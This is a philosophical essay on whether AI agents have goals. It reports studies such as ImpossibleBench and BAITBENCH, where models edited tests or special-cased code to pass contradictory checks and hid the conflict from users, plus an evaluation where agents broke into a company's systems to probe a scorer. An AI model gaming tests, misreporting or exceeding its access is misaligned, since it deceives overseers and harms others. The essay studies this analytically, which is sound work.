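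Their game with keys and chests is better evidence for the objectualist. The agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest brings a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a key was always worth having. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless to it. The object was the same in both settings, but in testing the agent could have keys without being able to use them, and it still pursued having them.

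The propositionalist can explain that by saying the agent wanted to have keys. But the game also displays the keys already collected in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect those. If its goal was to have those keys, it had already achieved it. An attraction to anything that looks like a key, with a fixed way of approaching it, explains this more easily. The agent resembles the sign-tracking rats that go to the lever when the food is elsewhere. The propositionalist can still answer that the agent mistook the picture for another key in the maze, and so acted on a false belief. The agent was a feedforward network that chose each move only from what was on the screen, so we can't expect it to remember which keys it had picked up. To decide between these explanations, we would want to know whether the agent still headed for keys when it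 had plenty of evidence that it couldn't pick them up.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Langosco and colleagues trained small networks to choose moves from screen images. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) puts language models in a comparable position. It takes programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects with many files, and changes the tests to contradict the specification. The "one-off" tasks alter one expected answer, so that if a function should return 4, the test requires 5. The "conflicting" tasks keep the correct test and add one that requires a different answer.

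A program that meets the specification fails these tests, so a model that passes has departed from the specification. Zhong and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The models could read and edit the test files, and could submit several times with feedback on what had failed. In the main experiments, the instructions told them to put the specification first, to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

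On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 54%. GPT-5's results varied a great deal with the setting:

| Tasks | Instructions | Impossible tasks that GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict, with an option to flag the task and stop | 9% |
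| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser | 92% |

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, and often left the tests unchanged but wrote code that behaved differently in the cases a test would check.

Like CoinRun, this experiment mainly varies the object. Correct code used to pass the tests, but now a model can't both write correct code and pass them. An objectualist can say that GPT-5 is drawn more strongly to passing tests than to correct code, at least on SWE-bench. The benchmark can't show which relation to passing tests the model pursues, because it measures only whether the changed tests pass when the model submits its work. A model that was content to reread an old report of passing tests would look honest on this measure,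 because it would leave the changed tests failing.

Making the tests read-only is a slightly better way to find out whether an agent has the goal of passing them, since it blocks one method and leaves the others. An agent with that goal should switch to another method. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests were particularly effective against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly relied on editing the tests, but didn't stop models from passing in other ways. However, the read-only condition worked by restoring the original files at scoring time, so a model that didn't realise this could keep editing because it believed the edits would count. We therefore can't tell from Opus 4.1's failure whether it lacked the goal of passing the tests and only had a habit of editing them.

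### Results with newer models

 

Models released since then still take such shortcuts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 attempts by five models at impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. Pressure in the prompt made cheating more likely. The SWE-bench rates call for caution, though, because the benchmark's own changes had broken some test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. Fixing a broken test file doesn't show that a model puts passing tests above following the specification.

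*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut, such as a leak between the training data and the test data, that can produce a high score without a valid result. Judges classed between 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) and 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the agents' solutions as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), by contrast, reports that earlier problems with Claude have been resolved in recent Claude models. The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different, but together they make it risky to infer a model's general goal from one benchmark.

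The effect of difficulty also depends on the tasks. An agent that cares somewhat about both correct code and passing tests should cheat more on hard bugs, where an honest repair is likely to fail. *Coding or Cheating?* fits this prediction, since more models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve. Zhong and colleagues instead found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. But no honest repair can pass an impossible test, so difficulty doesn't change an honest repair's chance of passing. It only makes the project harder to understand, and Zhong and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand a project even to cheat on it.

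Evaluators have to decide which outcome counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to complete long software tasks depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. When OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, investigators had to decide whether the agents were trying to steal the answer keys or to understand how the scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer.

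### Putting a number on goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far a system pursues a goal. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, quantifies how much ascribing a goal helps with that prediction.

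Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and moves one way or the other. Suppose that it moves towards the cheese 90% of the time. We begin by assigning utilities to the outcomes, say 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For each level of success the mouse might have, we then take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything about the mouse beyond its success. In this example, that behaviour has the form

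q(towards the cheese) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β))

where β says how reliably the mouse pursues the outcome. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches certainty. We choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does, which here is ln 3, or about 1.1, and gives q = 0.9. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability we assign to the mouse's move, compared with guessing at random:

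0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. Other mice would score as follows:

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as high as one that seeks it 90% of the time, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

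The utilities belong to states of affairs, namely that the mouse gets the cheese and that it doesn't. If we attached them to the cheese alone, the utility would be the same whatever the mouse did, because there is cheese in every trial, and even a mouse that never missed would score 0. We could instead leave the utility function open and ask whether the mouse is optimising *something* about a chosen variable. That sounds more like an objectual ascription, but the variable still needs values such as "gets the cheese" and "doesn't get the cheese", and the method searches for the utilities of those values that fit best.

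This doesn't show that the mouse has a propositional goal. A measure built from utility functions can only describe goals in terms of outcomes, and a mouse with a simple attraction to cheese and a fixed way of approaching it would score just as well.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish a goal from a step towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. If a coding agent can affect the user's satisfaction only through the test results, it will score at least as high for the test results as for the user's satisfaction. To separate the two, we would have to give the agent another way to affect the user's satisfaction.

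In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that an agent had to reach from one square to as many as four. The agent's goal-directedness score for reaching the region fell, because success became easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest square in the region, so a goal of reaching only the nearest squares predicted its moves better than the goal it was actually optimising.

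Trivial utility functions are a problem here too, because a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would tell us little to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. To score the chatbot that likes poetry, we would have to measure its effect on something other than its own text, such as whether users go on to write about poetry. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with the definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on which variables the observer picks, but how well the goal predicts the behaviour, given those variables, is a matter of fact.

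Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask a different question: given a goal in the prompt, how fully does a model use its abilities to achieve it? A model that fails because it can't measure a block is incompetent, but one that can measure it and doesn't bother is less goal-directed. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

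In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes, with some error each time. Suppose that random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, that the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and that it manages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75. Everitt and colleagues estimate the height the model's skill would allow by testing that skill separately and simulating what the model would build if it used the skill fully.

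Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. They took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, generated text saying it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly general about each model. However, all of the models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses.

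These tasks measure how hard a model tries, so they vary neither the object nor the relation. With a small change, the falling tower task could be used to distinguish between goals. In that task, the tower collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. If the tower instead collapsed after the model had finished, a model that wanted to have built a tower could stop, while a model that wanted a tower to be standing would have to rebuild it.

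Everitt and colleagues also leave aside any goals that training gave the model, such as keeping its answers short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success on a task is increasingly weak evidence of a capable system's goals, because a system with other goals may benefit from appearing helpful. It therefore examines the agents' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

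### Habits and unclear instructions

Perhaps none of these systems had the goals that observers ascribed to them. The CoinRun agent may just have had a habit of running right and jumping over whatever was in the way. This habit would have to be more flexible than a fixed sequence of moves, since the agent coped with levels it had never seen.

One detail favours this explanation. The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, and that the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. If the actor had based its moves on those estimates, it should have stayed at the wall, but it ran through the wall instead. The actor had learned from the critic's estimates but no longer followed them, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing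 a lever for food it no longer wants.

Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for goal-directedness, which compares how well two hypotheses predict a system's path: that the system is trying to reach some square of a grid, and that it is an unoptimised device. The test classified a system that reliably went to where the goal used to be as an agent, but not one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. However, a habit that covered every starting point would produce the same paths as the first system, so the test is better at distinguishing competent from incompetent behaviour than goals from habits.

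For language models, the instructions work as something like an outcome devaluation test. Telling a model that correct code matters more than passing flawed tests lowers the value of passing them without retraining the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%. A habit of making tests pass shouldn't be so easy to switch off. On SWE-bench the strict instructions made much less difference, and there GPT-5 looks more like the overtrained rat. Zhong and colleagues also found that models generally cheated more when they had tools, and suspect that this is because developers mostly train them in settings with tools. We'd expect the same of a habit, since habits are strongest in surroundings like those in which they formed.

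Habit explains the variety of methods less well. Code that satisfies two contradictory tests has to fit those particular tests, so a model can't have practised that exact solution. The habit would have to be something like "find a way to make the tests pass", which is hard to tell apart from a goal.

The other explanation is that the models misunderstood what people wanted. The loosest instructions told them to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, which was impossible, and programmers often treat tests as the more precise statement of what a program should do. When models could flag a task and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. An agent determined to pass the tests would not take that option, so GPT-5 may have thought it had to submit something that passed. UK AISI,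 the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models often described their cheating in its evaluations as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood.

Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation. In *BAITBENCH*, an explicit rule about what counted as a valid result lowered the rate of reward hacking by only about 6 percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reward hacked more often with the rule than without it. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether one action would break the rules and then chose a different prohibited action. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, only 72 of 264 cheating attempts came with a clear explanation of the conflict to the user. A model that thought it was following a sensible reading of unclear instructions would have had little reason to omit that explanation, though it may not have thought the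 conflict worth mentioning.

Explaining a result as a misunderstanding also doesn't eliminate goals. A model can misread a request only if it is responding to what it takes the request to be. The readings it might confuse, that the tests should pass and that the code should meet the specification, are both propositions. Someone who rejects goals altogether has to explain the result by habit instead.

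A variation on *ImpossibleBench* could test for a habit and also vary the agent's relation to the passing tests. In this version, a colleague fixes the bug just before the agent starts, and the agent can see that every test already passes. If the agent wants the tests to pass, it can report that there is nothing to do. If it wants to be the one who makes them pass, it has a reason to undo the colleague's fix and write its own. If it wants to see passing tests, it can run them again. If it only has a habit of editing code when someone mentions a bug, it will start editing.

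## How stable a goal must be before it can be ascribed

Suppose on Monday the agent sees that a colleague has already fixed the bug, and reports that there is nothing to do. On Tuesday the user words the same request a little differently, and the agent undoes the fix and writes its own. Perhaps it wanted different things on the two days. Perhaps one run was a slip, of the kind people make too. Or perhaps a system whose behavior changes with the wording doesn't want anything. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know how inconsistently a system can behave and still have a goal, and that depends on what makes it true that a system has a goal.

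### Solving for Karl's desires

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what all his parts are doing, and what would cause him to behave differently. The problem is to work out from these facts what he believes, wants and means. Lewis poses it to ask how the physical facts determine what is in Karl's mind, not as a task for anyone to carry out.

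Lewis answers that common sense contains a rough theory of persons, and that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that fit it best. Two of the six principles he draws from this theory matter most for desire. The principle of charity requires us to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires that we think he ought to have, while allowing for his history, such as an upbringing that may have taught him to like raw eel. The rationalisation principle requires us to credit him with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hopes to make this principle precise with decision theory. We list the things Karl might do at some moment as propositions, exactly one of which will come true. The one that comes true should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it, given the beliefs and desires we have ascribed.

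In this method, Lewis assumes from the start that desires are for propositions (or, as he later preferred, for properties). But he considers only belief and desire because he hopes that all other attitudes are patterns of these two, and he adds that we should also solve for any that are not. An objectualist about liking could therefore accept the whole method and expect to add liking to the list of attitudes we solve for.

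Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) asks how someone could interpret a speaker whose language they don't understand. The interpreter can't start with detailed information about what the speaker believes and intends, so they have to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Lewis complains that this approach puts too much weight on language. He would treat speech as one part of the speaker's behaviour and look for beliefs and desires that make sense of all of it. This difference matters when a coding agent writes that it should repair the code properly and then edits the test. The edit looks like a lapse if we begin with the agent's sentences. On Lewis's approach, the sentence is one more output to explain, and the agent may have written it because users like to read such things.

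Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposes predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, and he doesn't require us to look inside it. Lewis, by contrast, includes Karl's insides among the physical facts, because he takes beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour.

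Neither Dennett nor Lewis requires perfect consistency. Dennett starts from an ideal of rationality and lowers it as circumstances require. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) uses Lewis's letters and later papers to show that Lewis thought common sense credits people only with "near-enough rationality". Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation fits perfectly and several fit about equally well. He thought this might be true of a compulsive thief, whose desires are confused. In such a case, there may be no fact about exactly what the person wants.

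W. V. Quine thought indeterminacy went much further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his example of a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" fit the evidence equally well, and Quine concluded there is no fact about which translation is right. Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly and still differ. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude we had overlooked a principle.

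The last section tried to separate the goals "that the tests pass" and "that the grader give a high score". Both fit the same ordinary sessions, but we can switch off the grader to tell them apart, so they are less like Quine's example than they may seem. Lewis's physical facts include what Karl would do in circumstances that never arise, so an agent that has never encountered a broken grader may still have one of these goals and not the other.

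Elliott also reports that Lewis explained his view, that contents describe inner states by what they cause, by comparing contents to numbers on a temperature scale. Numbers can describe the temperature of water because the relations between hotter and colder things resemble the relations between numbers, though the water contains no numbers. In the same way, an agent can have a goal with propositional content although nothing inside it resembles a sentence. Lewis also thought there was more than one useful way to assign contents, so "drawn to passing tests" and "wants the tests to pass" may describe one state on two scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. But just as a temperature scale has to preserve the order from cold to hot, a scheme for describing desires has to preserve the way they combine with beliefs, and a scheme that assigns only objects, such as passing tests, can't do that alone.

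The comparison also shows why stability matters. Numbers would be useless for measuring temperature if rephrasing a question about two baths changed which one was hotter.

### Libraries and new names

Some sceptics think none of this applies to language models. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards them as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, and the writer Ted Chiang compares prompting one to searching a library for passages close to the prompt. If these comparisons are right, a model has no more wants than a library does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this idea and find it stronger than it looks. A simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is new, false and meaningful, but the program has no beliefs or desires.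 The sentence gets its meaning from the text the program started with.

New names are harder to explain for a sceptic who denies that models have intentions. A model asked for a story that renames a historical figure might write about "Marion Starlight", who is recognisably Robespierre. Nobody in the training data used that name for him, so the model can't have inherited the link between the name and the man. On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending it to refer to someone. The sceptic must either find another theory of naming or deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody.

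Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists have a simple solution, since on their view a model has intentions if these explain its behaviour well. A good explanation must make accurate predictions that cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. If we say that an apple falls because it wants to be on the ground, the explanation is easy to use but has little power, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple wants this. "She wants coffee" is a better explanation because it also predicts that she'll want less after several cups and may want some again tomorrow.

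They apply this to a model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history and lists Lu as someone who teaches, does research and reads French. We could in principle explain this answer from the model's weights, but it is much easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor. Ascribing a belief can be useful even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers to further questions about Lu were wildly inconsistent, ascribing the belief would no longer help us predict anything. If the same were true of every topic, interpretationists would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

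Lederman and Mahowald set no exact limit on inconsistency, and it's hard to see how they could. People shiver, make speech errors and invent memories, and we explain these without mentioning what the person wants. Whether we can ascribe goals to them depends on how much of their other behavior is explained by what they want.

Most of the examples concern belief, and the case for ascribing goals is weaker. We can predict what the model will write about Lu without supposing that it wants anything beyond answering the question. The new name does seem to require an intention, but a very local one, that "Marion Starlight" stand for Robespierre in this story. An observer who says the model also wants its users to be happy needs separate evidence that ascribing this desire makes the model's behavior easier to predict.

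According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions directly shows that they have beliefs and desires. This is a challenge for sceptics who routinely use words like "answer" and "suggest" for models. But a sceptic can reply that a railway timetable also answers questions in a loose sense, so Cappelen and Dever have to explain why a model does so in a stricter sense. Even if their argument succeeds, we learn little from it about what a model wants. A system that suggests a code fix might want the code to work, want the user to accept the suggestion, or just want to have suggested something.

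### Evidence from games

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models have internal representations. Their other condition is dispositions to act, and their evidence for it comes partly from experiments in which Mei and colleagues had models play economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. GPT-3 tended to make higher offers as proposer if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents.

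The same result might count against ascribing a goal to GPT-3. A player that wants as much money as possible should raise its offer after playing the responder only if it has learned more about which offers responders refuse. GPT-3 may have learned this, or the earlier text may just have made generous offers more likely, as a change of wording might. We could check by giving a model the same information about responders without having it play the responder. If its offers rose by the same amount, we could explain the change as a new belief with the same goal.

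Coding agents provide richer evidence because they divide a task into parts, write a plan, follow it, and try something else when it fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think interpretationists will naturally explain this behavior with beliefs, desires and intentions. They also see reasons for caution, since the user sets the objective and each session usually starts without memory of the last. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. If he is right, an agent's apparent goals might be a patchwork of pieces from pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request.

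Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as using many means towards one end. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poetry yesterday's agent was writing. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce different outputs in different conversations, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe.

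Ascribing a stable goal to an agent is justified only if it lets us predict which changes of wording will affect the agent's behaviour. An agent that wants to please the user should respond to signs of what the user would like and ignore an extra space at the end of the request. If the extra space changes its behaviour as much as a complaint does, the ascription has failed. Without such a test, "it wants to please the user" would fit almost any output, since we can nearly always imagine a user whom the output would please.

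Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the evidence about action is decisive. They are more hopeful about representationalism, the view that beliefs and desires are internal representations with the right causal roles, because researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more completely than a person's. But instability is a problem for this view too, because a representation that guides behaviour under one wording and not another may not play the role of a desire.

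### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Researchers have measured stability by asking models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer as a state of the world, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely each model was to choose one outcome over the other.

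They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. In their statistical model, an outcome *x* doesn't have a fixed utility. Each comparison draws its utility from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model chooses whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is therefore

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

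where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Suppose that the parrot has a mean of 1 and the property rights have a mean of 0. If both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances are 2, this falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%, although the average utilities haven't changed. The formula thus treats some inconsistency as noise around a stable preference.

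Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models expressed more decisive preferences, and that these preferences were seldom circular. Preferences are circular when a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. The researchers conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

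The results show that the models rank the descriptions fairly consistently. But a model that ranked sentences by how cheerful they sounded would also avoid circular rankings, and its ranking needn't affect what it does with tools. Lewis had a principle that a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say. He thought there should be a similar principle for desires but couldn't see how to state it. Studies of stated preferences need such a principle. In the coding experiments described earlier, GPT-5.6 usually cheated although it had never endorsed a shortcut in writing.

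Averaging over the order of the options can also hide instability. Suppose one model chooses the parrot 70% of the time in either position. Another always chooses the parrot when it comes first, but only 40% of the time when it comes second. Both averages are 70%, so the formula would fit the same utilities to both models, although the order strongly affects only one of them. A model that always picked option A would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Averaging is a sensible way to stop the order from distorting the ranking, but someone who wants to know whether the model has a goal at all should look at the two orders separately.

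Another problem is that the wording of the options can make a model's goal seem more exact than it is. As in Hao and Ho's forced choices, every option is a state of affairs, and "You receive a pet parrot" includes the kind of verb that Quine had to add to "I want a sloop". A model that likes parrots can express this here only as a preference for receiving one. Dennett describes a similar effect of language on people. A customer who orders baked beans doesn't expect the waiter to ask how many, and if they had to give a number, they would seem to have a more exact desire than they had before the question. So when small changes in wording reverse a model's choice between two detailed outcomes, its goal may have been less detailed than either of them.

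### Goals in long runs

A preference expressed in a single answer may not last. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long run by having them manage a simulated investment fund. The developer's instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new information and could buy or sell shares. Some companies suited its assigned goal and others suited a competing goal, such as maximizing profit.

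In one version, the agent also received news of more successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. None of these told it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues compared the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal with the share it invested that way when nobody put it under pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

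If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Each comparison was run 20 times and the scores were averaged.

All four agents drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the competing one significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The models all date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how far current agents drift.

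Chance alone could give a small drift score to an agent that doesn't drift, because Arike and colleagues counted a run as 0 if the agent kept to its goal better under pressure than without it. Suppose pressure has no real effect, but chance makes the share 0.1 higher in half the runs and 0.1 lower in the other half. The average score would then be 0.05 instead of 0, though chance of this kind can't explain a score of 0.93.

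Large scores don't show that the agent lacked a stable goal either. An agent that wanted the fund's stakeholders to be satisfied would follow the instructions at first and change its investments when the emails arrived, drifting from its instructions while keeping its own goal. The effect of the reminder fits this explanation, since an agent that wants to satisfy people should pay attention to emphasis. One could test the explanation by sending the same complaints from people the agent had no reason to satisfy, such as customers of a rival fund.

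Arike and colleagues also told some agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards lowering emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent was supposed to sell its high-emission shares and return to its main goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. This could be an early sign of what AI safety researchers call intrinsification, in which a system starts to pursue a means as an end. It could also reflect a tendency to repeat patterns in the text, which Arike and colleagues found grew along with the drift. An agent that has bought oil shares for many quarters may buy more because its record is full of such purchases, without coming to want profit for its own sake.

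This part of the experiment varies both the object and the agent's relation to it. Arike and colleagues scored buying unsuitable shares separately from failing to sell ones the agent already held. An agent that wants the fund's emissions to be low has a reason to stop buying oil shares and to sell the ones it holds. An agent that only repeats its earlier purchases would keep buying. If an agent stopped buying but didn't sell, neither "it is drawn to oil shares" nor "it wants low emissions" would describe it well. We would have to determine whether it wanted to keep its shares or had failed to notice that selling was part of the job.

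### Vague goals are easier to keep

Objectualists might argue that this instability supports their view, because an attraction to a thing could persist while preferences about that thing change. Suppose a user asks the poetry chatbot about gardening, and the chatbot might bring in poetry in any of five ways: composing a poem, quoting one, recommending a poet, praising a verse, or asking to read something the user has written. It does one of these in 90% of conversations, however the user words the question. But changing the wording can reduce how often it composes a poem from 60% of the time to 10%, with the chatbot mostly quoting poems instead.

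"It is drawn to poetry" is right 90% of the time under both wordings, while "it wants to compose a poem" is right 60% of the time under the first and 10% under the second. Someone who knew only that the chatbot was drawn to poetry would have to guess which of the five things it would do, and would be right about 0.9 / 5 = 18% of the time. In Lederman and Mahowald's terms, the attraction gains accuracy by giving up power. It is a better guide than the more specific goal only under the second wording, since 18% is more than 10% but less than 60%.

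A propositionalist can give up specificity for stability in the same way. "It wants poetry to come up in the conversation" is also right 90% of the time and leaves five possibilities open. It has a satisfaction condition, and it stays correct when the wording changes because it is vague. So instability under rewording counts against specific goals, whether or not their content is propositional.

Rewording can also reverse the relation between a model and a thing, and here the two views do come apart. Suppose that we fit utilities to two models' choices about writing and deleting poems and recipes:

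| | Model X: a poem | Model X: a recipe | Model Y: a poem | Model Y: a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The model deletes it | −3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Model X would rather write a poem than a recipe, but if it has to delete one, it would rather delete the recipe. Model Y would choose the poem in both cases, even when that means deleting it. We can express each of Y's utilities as the sum of a value for the object (2 for a poem, 0 for a recipe) and a value for the relation (1 for writing, −2 for deleting). We can't do this for X, because how much it favours the poem option depends on whether it is writing or deleting. A description of X's preferences therefore has to combine verb and object, as a proposition does.

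Y's attraction to poems survives a change of wording that reverses X's preference. But Y is an awkward example for an objectualist like Michelle Montague, because someone who likes poetry is usually reluctant to delete poems, and Y is keener to delete a poem than a recipe. Y looks more like a model that picks whichever option mentions poetry than one that likes it. To explain why a model protects poems as well as why it writes them, a liking must lead to different preferences about different relations to poems, such as writing and deleting them, and those preferences will be as vulnerable to rewording as any other model's.

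### What has the goal

A goal can look unstable because we have ascribed it to the wrong thing. If two people share an email account, someone who assumes it has one owner will think that person keeps changing their mind. With a language model, the goal might belong to the weights, to the character that training has given the model, or to a single conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation contains a separate agent. If so, a difference between the goals in Monday's conversation and Tuesday's is not a sign of instability, because the goals belong to different agents.

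The more narrowly we define the bearer of a goal, the less we can learn about that goal from behaviour in other settings. If each conversation contains a new agent, Monday's session gives us no direct evidence about what Tuesday's agent wants. We would need a reason to expect the two to be alike, and the obvious reason is that they run on the same weights. If every change of wording created a new agent, no agent could ever fail a test of stability. Treating the conversation as the bearer is useful only if the goal also survives changes within the conversation, such as a failed repair or an unhappy email.

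Lewis (1983), in his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, argues for looking beyond the individual when interpreting someone. He considers a model of Texas Instruments calculator in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what the state does. In one defective calculator of this model, the state doesn't have its usual effects. Lewis thinks it still counts as having that number in the register, since that is what the state is for in calculators of its kind. Similarly, Karl might count as wanting fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even though the best interpretation of Karl alone wouldn't include this desire.

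If we treat all runs of one coding model as a kind, Tuesday's agent might want the tests to pass even though it behaved oddly. It would only have to be in the state that normally leads those runs to get the tests passing. But the kind could also be all runs with the same developer instructions, or all runs in which the agent has tools, and the state might have different effects in these groups. Lewis foresaw this difficulty for people, and accepted that their attitudes are indeterminate where equally good choices of kind give different answers. The difficulty is more serious for models, since developers can run the same weights with thousands of different instructions.

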